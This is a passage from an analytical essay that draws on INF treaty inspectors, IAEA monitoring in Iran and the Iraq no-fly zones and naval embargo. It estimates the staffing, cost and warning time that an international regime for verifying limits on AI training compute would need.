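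Most of these inspectors worked for a private company. The United States had created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out the treaty, and it wanted to keep the agency small. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract to supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors. The agency provided the commander, the deputy and the treaty specialists. Hughes needed time to hire and train, so for the first six weeks the agency used teams trained for other inspections and replaced them every 15 days. The Hughes staff included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs.

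Tours were short. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) gives a typical rotation of about three weeks at such a site. Two American colonels alternated as commander every three to four weeks for the first 16 months, a rotation factor of 2. On the Soviet side, nine men took turns leading the Magna team between July 1988 and May 1991, usually for about two months at a time, and five of them returned at least once. Some contractors stayed longer, which gave the American station more continuity. Sanders was still working there 21 months after she arrived, presumably with leave in between.

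In the first weeks, each American shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. By Sanders's time everyone, including the nurse, worked 12-hour shifts several times a week on top of their own jobs. The Soviets at Magna worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals.

Judging by these numbers, the earlier estimate of 17 employees per data centre is probably too low. That estimate assumed two posts, or 8.4 people on site at any time. Four posts at 40 hours a week would take 16.8 people, and Votkinsk had another 13 or so to command, translate, repair, cook and treat the sick. If everyone had rotated like the colonels, the station would have needed 60 people. A data centre near a large town could manage with fewer, since inspectors could buy meals there. But the host also has to supply people. The Congressional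 Budget Office lists escorts, translators on call at all times, and guards both to protect the inspectors and to stop them spying.

American auditors put the average US cost of the two stations at $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, compared with an official forecast of $30 million to $50 million. The auditors' figure leaves out most of the pay of the agency's military staff, who were treated as free in the accounts. The stations were a modest part of the agency's spending, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* put at $82.9 million for the whole treaty in 1988.

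### What the inspectors measured

The inspectors at Votkinsk could not enter the factory. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched the road and railway line through the main gate, which any missile had to use to leave. The plant could have at most two other exits, and the inspecting side could fit these with sensors.

Under the protocol, the host had to declare in advance any shipment leaving the factory that was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage. The inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, and any that was too small or too light left without further inspection. If a vehicle was big enough but the host declared that it held no missile, the inspectors looked inside. If they found a large container or a covered object, the host had to show that it was not a missile.

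A railcar with a declared missile was harder to judge, because the inspectors had to identify the missile without taking it out of its canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so the inspectors were looking for a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister. They could pass the railcar through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine, and up to eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

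Until CargoScan worked, in March 1990, those eight openings were the strongest check available. If N missiles leave in a year, k of them banned, and the inspectors open m at random, the chance that they catch at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Assume that 50 missiles left in a year. A single SS-20 among them would have had a 16% chance of discovery, while ten would have had an 86% chance. The check was therefore weak against one illegal missile and strong against a number that would have mattered militarily. Random checks would protect a compute limit less well, because one forbidden training run may be all that a violator needs.

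According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 400 and 500 vehicles a week came and went at Magna, and Soviet inspectors checked their cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. They were looking for cargo that exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The treaty also allowed them an X-ray machine, but they chose not to install one.

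### The CargoScan dispute

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that American officials thought their own side sometimes caused delays through technological "overkill". The worst case was CargoScan, which was not ready for use until January 1990, a year and a half after the station opened, and the Soviets then disputed that it was ready. They objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the safety arrangements. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at the site, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets also worried about what X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and which design details they would reveal.

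On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory gate. The American commander asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the car into a building inside the American compound while their governments talked, and they watched it together there for eight days. Lifflander recalls that the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor while the two sides threw a football around. The Soviet Defence Ministry, the factory's customer, charged the factory a total of $27,000 for late delivery.

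On 9 March the Soviets announced that the car would leave unscanned. The commander declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, then had photographs taken and used one of the eight canister openings. The missile had three stages and appeared to be an SS-25. The car left that night. The inspectors had no means of stopping a train, and two more railcars left unscanned despite American objections.

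Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), this was probably the highest-level complaint the treaty had yet produced. Baker had a domestic reason to act, because conservative critics could have used the episode against the larger arms treaties then under negotiation. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on procedural changes that still let the machine do its job. By the end of March it was scanning railcars. According to Lifflander, the Americans recorded the affair as an "ambiguity" instead of a violation.

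The inspectors had another way to identify the missile, which made the dispute much less dangerous. The missile could also sit in a shed while diplomats argued, whereas a training run continues unless someone halts it. By the earlier estimate, 50,000 H100s need six days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the run would have finished before the railcar moved. A compute treaty would therefore need something like OpenAI's internal rule of pausing when in doubt, and the host would have to accept the delay from every false alarm.

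### Would the same arrangement work at a data centre?

The stations were affordable partly because there were only two, at Votkinsk and Magna. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 31 declared facilities in the United States and 133 in the former Soviet Union. At the rest, the two sides relied on visits, with up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 a year by the end. There would be more AI data centres than missile factories. The previous section estimated that the chips BIS had approved for China would fill 88 sites, assuming 10,000 chips at each. At the same cost per station as Votkinsk and Magna, staffing 88 stations abroad and hosting 88 at home would cost the United States about $1.1 billion a year in 1989 dollars. That is close to $3 billion today, or about twelve times the 2026 budget of BIS. Resident inspection looks realistic only for a few of the largest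 sites.

The inspectors were also looking for a large object that had to pass them to be of any use. Chips are similar in that a guard at the door can count racks going in and out, but the count doesn't show whether the chips are running a permitted job or a forbidden one. A model trained in a forbidden run is even easier to get past a guard. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fits on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive, and it can also leave over the network. A station at the gate could therefore help enforce a cap on chips, but a cap on training would require evidence from inside the facility.

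*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the RAND working paper's lead author, is more optimistic. It argues that the main foreseeable obstacles to checking large-scale training are no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame, provided that somebody first develops secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and that states start with a limited system they can expand. INF is a good precedent for starting with a limited system, because the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. Developing the chip checks is most of the problem. At Votkinsk the Soviets objected to a machine that might show too much of one missile, and an AI company would have more to lose from a device that could read its model.

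Reciprocity kept each side's demands in check, since whatever one host did to its guests, the other could do in return. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the two teams moved into permanent housing within about two weeks of each other. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the American side had insisted on stations at factory gates and accepted Soviet inspectors at a working private plant in return. This is a useful precedent for privately owned data centres. The United States and China could probably make a similar exchange, since both have large sites. It would be harder to offer anything equivalent to a country that hosts foreign-owned chips but has no AI developers of its own to protect.

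The thirteen-year term also made the stations easier to accept. After the second year, both would close early if the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned one. But the ban had no end date, so it had no inspectors for its last 18 years. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Keeping the Americans at Votkinsk would not necessarily have prevented this, because they could see only what left one factory. A fixed term would suit an AI pause of a year or two, but nobody can set the end date in advance if the limit has to last until researchers solve a safety problem, as Lifland expects.

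### Inspectors in other treaties

INF was typical of treaties between two states, in which each party usually inspects the other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. Uppsala University published it after a two-day research event in April 2026. The states inspect each other in 95% of the bilateral cases. Inspectors from an international body appear in 4.9% of the bilateral cases and 47.4% of the multilateral ones. These bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report from a distance, at 8 to 9 times the rate of states inspecting each other. The post concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits to investigate anomalies.

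The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The post doesn't give the counts behind it, and they may be very small. For example, 4.9% could be 2 cases out of 41. If states inspecting each other had used remote monitoring in only two cases, one more would cut the ratio by a third. The subject of the treaty may also explain the pattern better than the choice of inspector. International bodies often monitor nuclear material or listen for nuclear tests, and instruments do both well. The result also depends on how remote monitoring is defined. Votkinsk had closed-circuit television, vehicle sensors and an X-ray machine, but the people who read them lived beside the factory. Finally, a count of mechanisms doesn't show how well any of them worked.

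Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise a staffing problem that INF largely avoided. They put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Remote monitoring would reduce the number of such people an inspectorate needs on site, though perhaps not by as much as the post implies, since the instruments at Votkinsk were the reason for hiring up to 23 contractors.

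## Nuclear inspectors in Iran since 2016

International inspectors in Iran relied on remote monitoring far more than the American team at Votkinsk did. They were checking whether Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, did not sign the deal but began verifying Iran's compliance on 16 January 2016.

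The main limits concerned uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium as a gas. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran agreed to stop at 3.67%, to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and to cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016), the enrichment cap was to last 15 years, surveillance of centrifuge manufacturing 20 years, and access to uranium mines 25 years.

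Iran also had older obligations with no end date. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it must let the agency check all its declared nuclear material. The deal added the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared facilities, and some monitoring that the Protocol does not require.

### How eight inspectors covered 27 locations

Dawn (2018) reported on a March 2018 press conference where Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, described the agency's work in Iran. According to the IAEA text of his remarks, inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year on the ground. They had attached about 2,000 seals to material and equipment, and had made more than 60 short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol since the deal took effect.

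If each of the 3,000 days is a day one inspector spent in Iran, the agency had an average of 8.2 people there at a time. They covered 18 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations. By the earlier formula, staffing two posts around the clock at each of the 18 facilities would have required 151 people on site. That many would be unnecessary, since a small research reactor hardly needs a night watch, but the same staffing at just four major plants would have required 34.

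The agency used instruments to monitor what its inspectors could not watch in person. A camera can record a store of centrifuges all night, and an inspector can review the pictures later. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, so the inspector need not measure its contents again. The agency's cameras in Iran produced hundreds of thousands of images a day, about half of the images it collected worldwide. Electronic seals and automatic data collection replaced a manual process that took days, according to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*.

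The online enrichment monitor probably saved the most time. It fits onto a pipe and measures how enriched the gas inside is. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that before the agency installed one at the Natanz plant, inspectors had to ship samples to Austria and wait three weeks or more for a result. The monitor works because all the gas from a set of centrifuges leaves through a few pipes, and the deal limits the same enrichment level that the monitor measures. No equivalent exists for a data centre, where inspectors cannot identify a forbidden run from power use alone.

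The agency had many more inspectors available than it sent. Iran had been limiting visas, which excluded experts from some Western countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), but under the deal it agreed to accept about 150 designated inspectors. Spread evenly, 3,000 days a year is 20 days for each inspector. They could work in other countries the rest of the time, so nobody had to live behind a fence for months as the inspectors at Votkinsk did. Iran could still reject individuals, and it accepted only citizens of countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans.

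Remote monitoring also moves work from the site to the office. In 2018 the agency's safeguards operation had 918 staff and contractors and spent 13,612 days in the field worldwide, according to IAEA totals. That is about 25 staff and contractors for each person in the field on an average day. Iran took up 22% of the field days, so a proportional share of the staff and contractors would be about 200 people. If data centres needed the same number of people per location, the 88 sites estimated earlier for China would need about 650, less than half the 1,480 needed for a permanent watch. This estimate assumes instruments that nobody has built yet.

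The arrangement was cheap. Amano asked for an extra €9.2 million a year, according to an IAEA statement, with €3.0 million for the Additional Protocol and the rest for the deal's other commitments. Safeguards in Iran already cost about €12 million a year by 2013, more than in any country except Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Most of that paid for non-routine work, such as analysing several thousand samples. The two sums total about €21 million a year, or roughly $32 million in today's money. The United States paid about the same for the two INF stations, also adjusted for inflation.

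Even so, the funding was never secure. In August 2015 the IAEA warned that it would run out of funds for Iran by the end of September, according to DW's *IAEA requires more money for Iran nuclear work* (2015). Ten years later, voluntary contributions still covered €4.6 million of the €10.4 million annual cost of verifying the deal and the Protocol. At the end of August 2025, the agency had pledges to last until the following January, although the commitments it was verifying were supposed to run for up to 25 years.

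The IAEA carried out 402 inspections in Iran in 2016, up from 211 in 2013, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the nuclear deal, argued that some of the inspection programme may have become less intrusive. FDD (2017) recommended counting the days that inspectors worked instead of their visits. That is fair, although neither count shows what inspectors were free to look at.

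### How access shrank, 2018 to 2025

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. The inspectors stayed, and Iran continued to comply. Press TV (2018), the Iranian state broadcaster, reported that on 30 August the IAEA confirmed for the second time since the American exit that Iran was within the limits. An IAEA review of the year reports the same and adds that inspectors got into every site they needed to visit. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, and inspectors were still in the country to measure the excess.

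Access began to shrink on 23 February 2021, when Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2023). Inspectors could no longer make short-notice visits beyond declared facilities or enter the workshops that made and tested centrifuges. Iran also stopped applying a rule that required it to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Iran claims that the rule's original version applies again, which normally requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives, but the IAEA disagrees.

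Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras went on recording and Iran kept the footage. Iran was to hand it over if the United States lifted sanctions, but never did. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, Iran took down 27 cameras.

Inspectors could still catch violations at the plants they visited. In early 2023 they found that Iran had changed how centrifuges were connected at Fordow, an enrichment plant built under a mountain, without telling them in advance. The agency then increased the "frequency and intensity" of its checks there (quoted by Crisis Group). Iran's nuclear chief called the agency's account incorrect.

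That September, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group for Iran. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. Iran had a legal right to reject individuals, so it could weaken the inspections without breaking a rule. The agency had 150 inspectors on its list and could still fill the places, but a replacement who has never seen a plant is less likely to notice a change in its piping.

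### From inspection to air strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its NPT obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, much as the UN had done in Iraq before the air strikes of 1998. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives this sequence and reports that the strikes hit seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material.

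In July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could restart, and inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*, but did not get into the bombed ones.

UN sanctions came back in late September. The deal's "snapback" mechanism was meant to stop Russia or China from shielding Iran. Once a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August, less than two months before their right to do so expired. The returning resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, which is much stricter than the deal, but by then the agency had no way to check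 whether Iran was complying. On 20 November the board demanded information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war, and inspections stopped once more. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum in June on ending the war. Grossi said of renewed inspections, "This is going to happen", according to the South China Morning Post's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026). Inspections have not resumed, apart from visits to the Bushehr power station.

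In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia and China, which both have vetoes there, had objected, Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reports. In its newest report, from 13 November, the agency states that it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

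Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November Eslami said the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

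The agency still has satellite pictures. Early in 2026 it saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants but could not tell what the activity was for, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Grossi told the Security Council in October that outside observation cannot replace access, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

### Why later access cannot fill the gap

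Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. The IAEA has lost this record for all the material it had previously verified at the bombed sites. Inspectors could not recover it by going back and counting what they found.

The reason lies in how they check a stockpile. They compare the amount they expect with the amount they find:

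M = B + P − R − E

Here B is the stock at the start of a period, P is what the plant produced or received, R is what left, E is what inspectors measure at the end, and M is the material unaccounted for. While cameras, seals and enrichment monitors are working, inspectors have their own evidence of P and R. During a gap in monitoring, they have only Iran's records. If Iran enriched another 50 kg during the gap, moved it elsewhere and left it out of the records, P and R would both be 50 kg too low, and M would still be zero. Inspectors could measure E accurately once they regained access, but that measurement could not reveal the missing 50 kg.

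Before the first strikes, the agency's record of Iran's enriched uranium was very good. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that. By the agency's yardstick, the full amount would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. That is about 44 kg per bomb, more than five times the unverified 8 kg. If Iran presented 397 kg and said the rest was under rubble, inspectors would have to dig out about one bomb's worth of uranium or take Iran's word for it.

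The gap for centrifuges is older, because inspectors have been unable to check the workshops since February 2021. Assuming the workshops could have made 100 machines a month undetected, up to 5,200 could have been unaccounted for by June 2025. Renewed access would stop that number from growing but would not reduce it.

Inspectors can narrow a gap if the host country wants to help, but a government that is hiding something has no reason to provide honest records. In the early 1990s South Africa, which had given up its bombs, opened old operating records so that the agency could reconstruct how much uranium the country had enriched. Even then, the agency could only judge that the records were consistent.

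Grossi also complained in September that his agency was losing its "institutional memory" of the Iranian programme, according to Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026). If inspectors stay three years on average, as assumed earlier, around 40% of those who knew the plants in June 2025 would have left by now.

A gap in monitoring AI compute would be harder to repair than a gap in monitoring uranium, because inspectors might one day find hidden uranium, but a finished computation leaves no material to measure. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after a month would find every chip in its rack even if the site had completed a forbidden run. Sealed devices could keep logging the chips' work while inspectors were away, but the host would have to hand over the logs later. Iran's refusal to hand over its camera footage suggests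 that the devices should send their logs out of the country as they record them.

### A year's warning, then a week's

In 2016 American officials estimated Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at about 12 months. Inspectors carried out 402 inspections across the country that year, more than one a day. A dispute over access to a suspicious undeclared site could take up to 54 days, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal*. Even after the longest delay, other governments would have had about ten months to respond.

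The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that by November 2024 Iran could have made its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less, and almost enough for ten bombs in a month. The time had fallen so far because Iran was starting from uranium enriched to 60%, by which point nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is done. Inspectors visited almost daily until June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

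So the inspectors came about as often as before, but the warning time they could give had shrunk by a factor of about 50. The institute pointed out that Iran could have hindered prompt detection by delaying the inspectors' access. A delay of a few days would have used up most of the week, and a laboratory result that takes three weeks would have come too late. Building a usable bomb takes longer than making the uranium, probably by months, so Iran would not have had a finished weapon after a week, but other countries would no longer have known where the material was.

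An AI site with 50,000 H100s has this problem from the first day, because its six-day breakout time is slightly shorter than Iran's was in 2024. Daily visits to such a site would be of little use if the host could argue about access for 54 days, or even six.

### Did verification fail, or did politics?

Defenders of the deal can point to a strong record. Inspectors reached every site they asked to visit, Iran stayed within the limits for more than a year after the United States left the deal, and the agency accurately measured the later breaches. Iran openly announced its reductions in inspectors' access, so no one had to detect them. On this view, the inspections worked, and the governments were to blame for losing the benefits.

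Iran's foreign minister made a version of this argument in February, when he said that the American withdrawal had badly damaged trust. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial, answers that Iran's NPT obligations never depended on the deal and that nothing forced Iran to build up its stock of 60% uranium. The legal point is sound, and the agency takes the same position. But it doesn't explain how to get inspectors into a site when Iran refuses them entry. In practice, inspections under both the deal and the NPT needed Iran's consent, regardless of what the law required.

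A more serious criticism is that monitoring was never sustained if it could not survive a change of government. The deal was less than three years old when a new American president withdrew from it. Its extra monitoring lasted five years and one month, although the planned terms ran for up to 25 years. That is a poor result for an arrangement meant to outlast several elections, but it would be long enough for an AI pause of a year or two. The inspections also continued for 33 months after the United States left, so one party's exit does not necessarily end them at once.

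The air strikes have added an obstacle to inspection that did not exist in 2018. Iran now says that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. It is hard to know whether they have, and the main plants were already visible from space. But other hosts will have noticed that Israel attacked the day after the board's finding, and that allowing inspections did not protect the sites. A government would be reluctant to allow inspections of its AI sites if it expected a bad report to be followed by strikes on them.

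For a compute limit, the second criticism matters more, because Iran's consent gave the world some time even after the deal broke down. Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and given up most of its enriched uranium, so it needed years to cut its breakout time from 12 months to one week. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips still installed and powered would have nothing to rebuild. Inspectors alone would not create a comparable delay, so the treaty would also have to put many of the chips out of reach beforehand, for example in storage abroad.

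## Air patrols, ships and inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had much less say over its inspections than Iran did. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The UN had imposed a trade embargo after the invasion and meant to keep it until Iraq disarmed.

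For most of the next twelve years, American and British aircraft patrolled Iraq's airspace and warships searched merchant ships for cargo that broke the embargo. Inspectors looked for the weapons, except during the four years when Iraq kept them out. A compute limit imposed on an unwilling country might need similar measures.

### The no-fly zones

In spring 1991, Iraqi helicopters attacked Kurds who had risen against President Saddam Hussein. That April, the coalition banned Iraqi military flights north of the 36th parallel. In August 1992, after air attacks on Shiites in the southern marshes, it also banned them south of the 32nd parallel. The patrols that enforced these bans became known as Operations Northern Watch and Southern Watch. Together they covered about 62% of the country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Before the War* (2004), which also gives the normal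 strength of each operation. The sortie counts in the table (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) come from another article in the same magazine.

| | Northern zone | Southern zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 16,871 square miles | 87,729 square miles |
| Personnel | 1,400 | More than 6,000 |
| Aircraft | 45 | 150 |
| Main host country | Turkey | Saudi Arabia |
| US sorties in 1996 | 4,500 | 28,800 |

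American aircraft flew about 91 sorties a day. The fighters needed radar aircraft to direct them, tankers to refuel them and reconnaissance aircraft to watch the ground. By 2003 American and British crews had flown more than 300,000 sorties without losing a crewed aircraft to Iraqi fire.

The two zones cost an estimated $1.1 billion a year in 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Deployment* (2000). That is roughly $2 billion in today's money, more than 60 times what the IAEA's inspections in Iran cost under the 2015 deal. The magazine's *Legacy of the Air Blockades* (2003) puts the total at about $12 billion. These sums are probably too low, because the Pentagon usually counted only the extra spending an operation caused, not regular pay or the price of the aircraft.

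The cost was also hard to predict. American operations around Iraq cost a total of $106 million in fiscal year 1992 and $1.64 billion in 1998, when Washington sent extra forces during a dispute over inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars and Recent U.S. Overseas Military Operations* (2001). Budgets were slow to reflect changes in operations. For years the Air Force relied mainly on supplementary funding to pay for such operations. After the 2003 invasion had made the patrols unnecessary, the administration's budget request still included $1.4 billion to continue them and a related operation in 2004, as GAO pointed out.

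The patrols needed the consent of Iraq's neighbours, though not of Iraq itself. Turkey authorised the northern operation for only six months at a time. Saudi Arabia let patrols take off from its bases, but in early 1998 it would not let the United States use them to attack Iraq. Kuwait was willing to allow attacks from its own bases. The American presence was unpopular with conservative Saudis, and in June 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 US airmen at their housing in Dhahran. The Air Force then moved most of its people to a remote desert base, where they were safer but had very little to do off duty.

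The patrols had no set end date. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northern Watch*, their aim had grown by 2000 from protecting Kurds and Shiites to containing Saddam's government. That made it hard to say what, short of his fall, would allow the patrols to end.

### Five fighters for each one on patrol

Thaler and Norton (1998) calculated how many fighters the Air Force needed to keep one deployed all year, in *Air Force Operations Overseas in Peacetime*, a study for the research institute RAND. The Air Force wanted its crews to spend at most 120 days a year away from home. Training and exercises took about 50 of those days, which left 70 for operations. Keeping one fighter deployed therefore took 365 / 70 = 5.2 fighters with their crews. This rotation factor compares with the 2 assumed earlier for inspectors. Crews based in Europe had only 60 days for operations, which raised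 the factor to 6.1, and part-time reservists had about ten, which raised it to 36.5.

On 30 September 1996 the Air Force had 146 fighters deployed on temporary operations, mostly over Iraq and Bosnia. Thaler and Norton estimated that a force of about 1,450 fighters could sustain 154. The margin was small partly because the Pentagon was reluctant to move fighters from Japan and South Korea. The estimate was also generous because it used 120 days as the average, though the Air Force had meant that as a maximum. With an average of 100 days, the sustainable number fell to about 113.

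Specialised aircraft were in even shorter supply. Radar planes and radar-jamming planes spent nearly half their flying hours on such operations, and meeting demand for some types would have required about twice the existing fleet. An AI inspectorate would probably have a similar shortage, with enough people to watch entrances but too few engineers who can interpret a chip's logs.

If inspectors could spend only 70 days a year on site, the data centre in the earlier example would need about 44 employees instead of 17, and 88 sites would need about 3,800 instead of 1,480. The right numbers are probably in between, because inspectors don't have to spend time training for a different war.

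The Air Force took eight years to organise itself for the patrols. According to General Michael Ryan, then its chief of staff, its leaders at first expected them to be temporary. The Air Force often sent crews to the Gulf at short notice, their home bases ran short of staff, and reservists could not help much because they needed time to arrange leave from civilian jobs. In 1999 Ryan divided the force into ten groups, which would deploy two at a time, each for 90 days in every 15 months.

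That schedule has a rotation factor of 5, which means 72 days deployed a year, close to the 70 that Thaler and Norton had assumed. It didn't reduce the number of aircraft needed over Iraq, but people knew when they would leave and return. Each pair of groups was also larger than its missions required, according to GAO's *Force Structure*, which left some slack. The schedule lasted less than four years. By June 2003 the Air Force had suspended the 90-day deployments indefinitely, Air Force Magazine (2003) reported.

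Many experienced pilots had already left. In 1998 the rate at which pilots quit at the end of their required service was 80% higher than the year before, and the Air Force expected to be nearly 800 pilots short by December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Sandbox* (1998). Training a pilot to the point where most could leave cost $5.9 million, so replacing 800 would cost $4.7 billion, more than the cost of running both zones for four years.

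The patrols caused only part of that loss. Airlines were hiring heavily, and only 19% of departing pilots surveyed named the pace of operations as a reason for leaving, though no other reason was more common. Congress raised the bonus for staying from $12,000 to $22,000 a year, but only about 40% of the pilots offered a bonus took one. An inspectorate would face similar competition for staff from AI companies.

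Pilots also lost skills while they were away. On most patrols they did little more than fly in circles, which the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich described as "the difference between being a fighter pilot and an airline pilot" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Troops Pay Price in Cycle of Deployments*. Some combat units needed more than a year to recover their wartime skills after peacetime operations of this sort, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (1999). But the last American co-commander of the northern zone thought the patrols were better training than the Air Force's main combat exercise, because the threat was real. By then Iraq was regularly shooting at patrols.

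General Richard Hawley, who commanded most of the fighters based in the United States, wanted to cut tours from 90 days to 45 and shrink the force over Iraq. Shorter tours would have kept crews in better practice, but unless the force also shrank, each crew would have had to go twice as often.

### Ships, and the oil they could not stop

The naval force needed far fewer people after the war. In its first eight months, from August 1990, more than 165 warships from 14 allied nations challenged over 9,000 merchant ships and boarded more than 1,100, according to the U.S. Navy. A decade later it averaged four to six ships on station. Most were American or British, but all 17 nations in the coalition contributed from time to time, according to StrategyPage (2001).

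A warship's crew first questioned a merchant ship's crew by radio. If the answers were suspicious, up to a dozen armed sailors boarded the ship, or Navy SEALs did if the merchant crew seemed dangerous. By January 2003 the force had questioned over 40,000 ships, boarded 17,500 and diverted 2,000 for real or suspected smuggling, according to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2003).

The share of boarded ships that the force diverted rose. The United Nations (1996) reported nearly 10,000 boardings and more than 550 diversions by early 1996, or about 5.5%. Subtracting those from the 2003 totals leaves roughly 7,500 boardings and 1,450 diversions for the later years, or about 19%. The sailors may have become better at choosing ships, or there may have been more smugglers. As with BIS's inspections of exported goods, a rising diversion rate doesn't show how much smuggled cargo got through.

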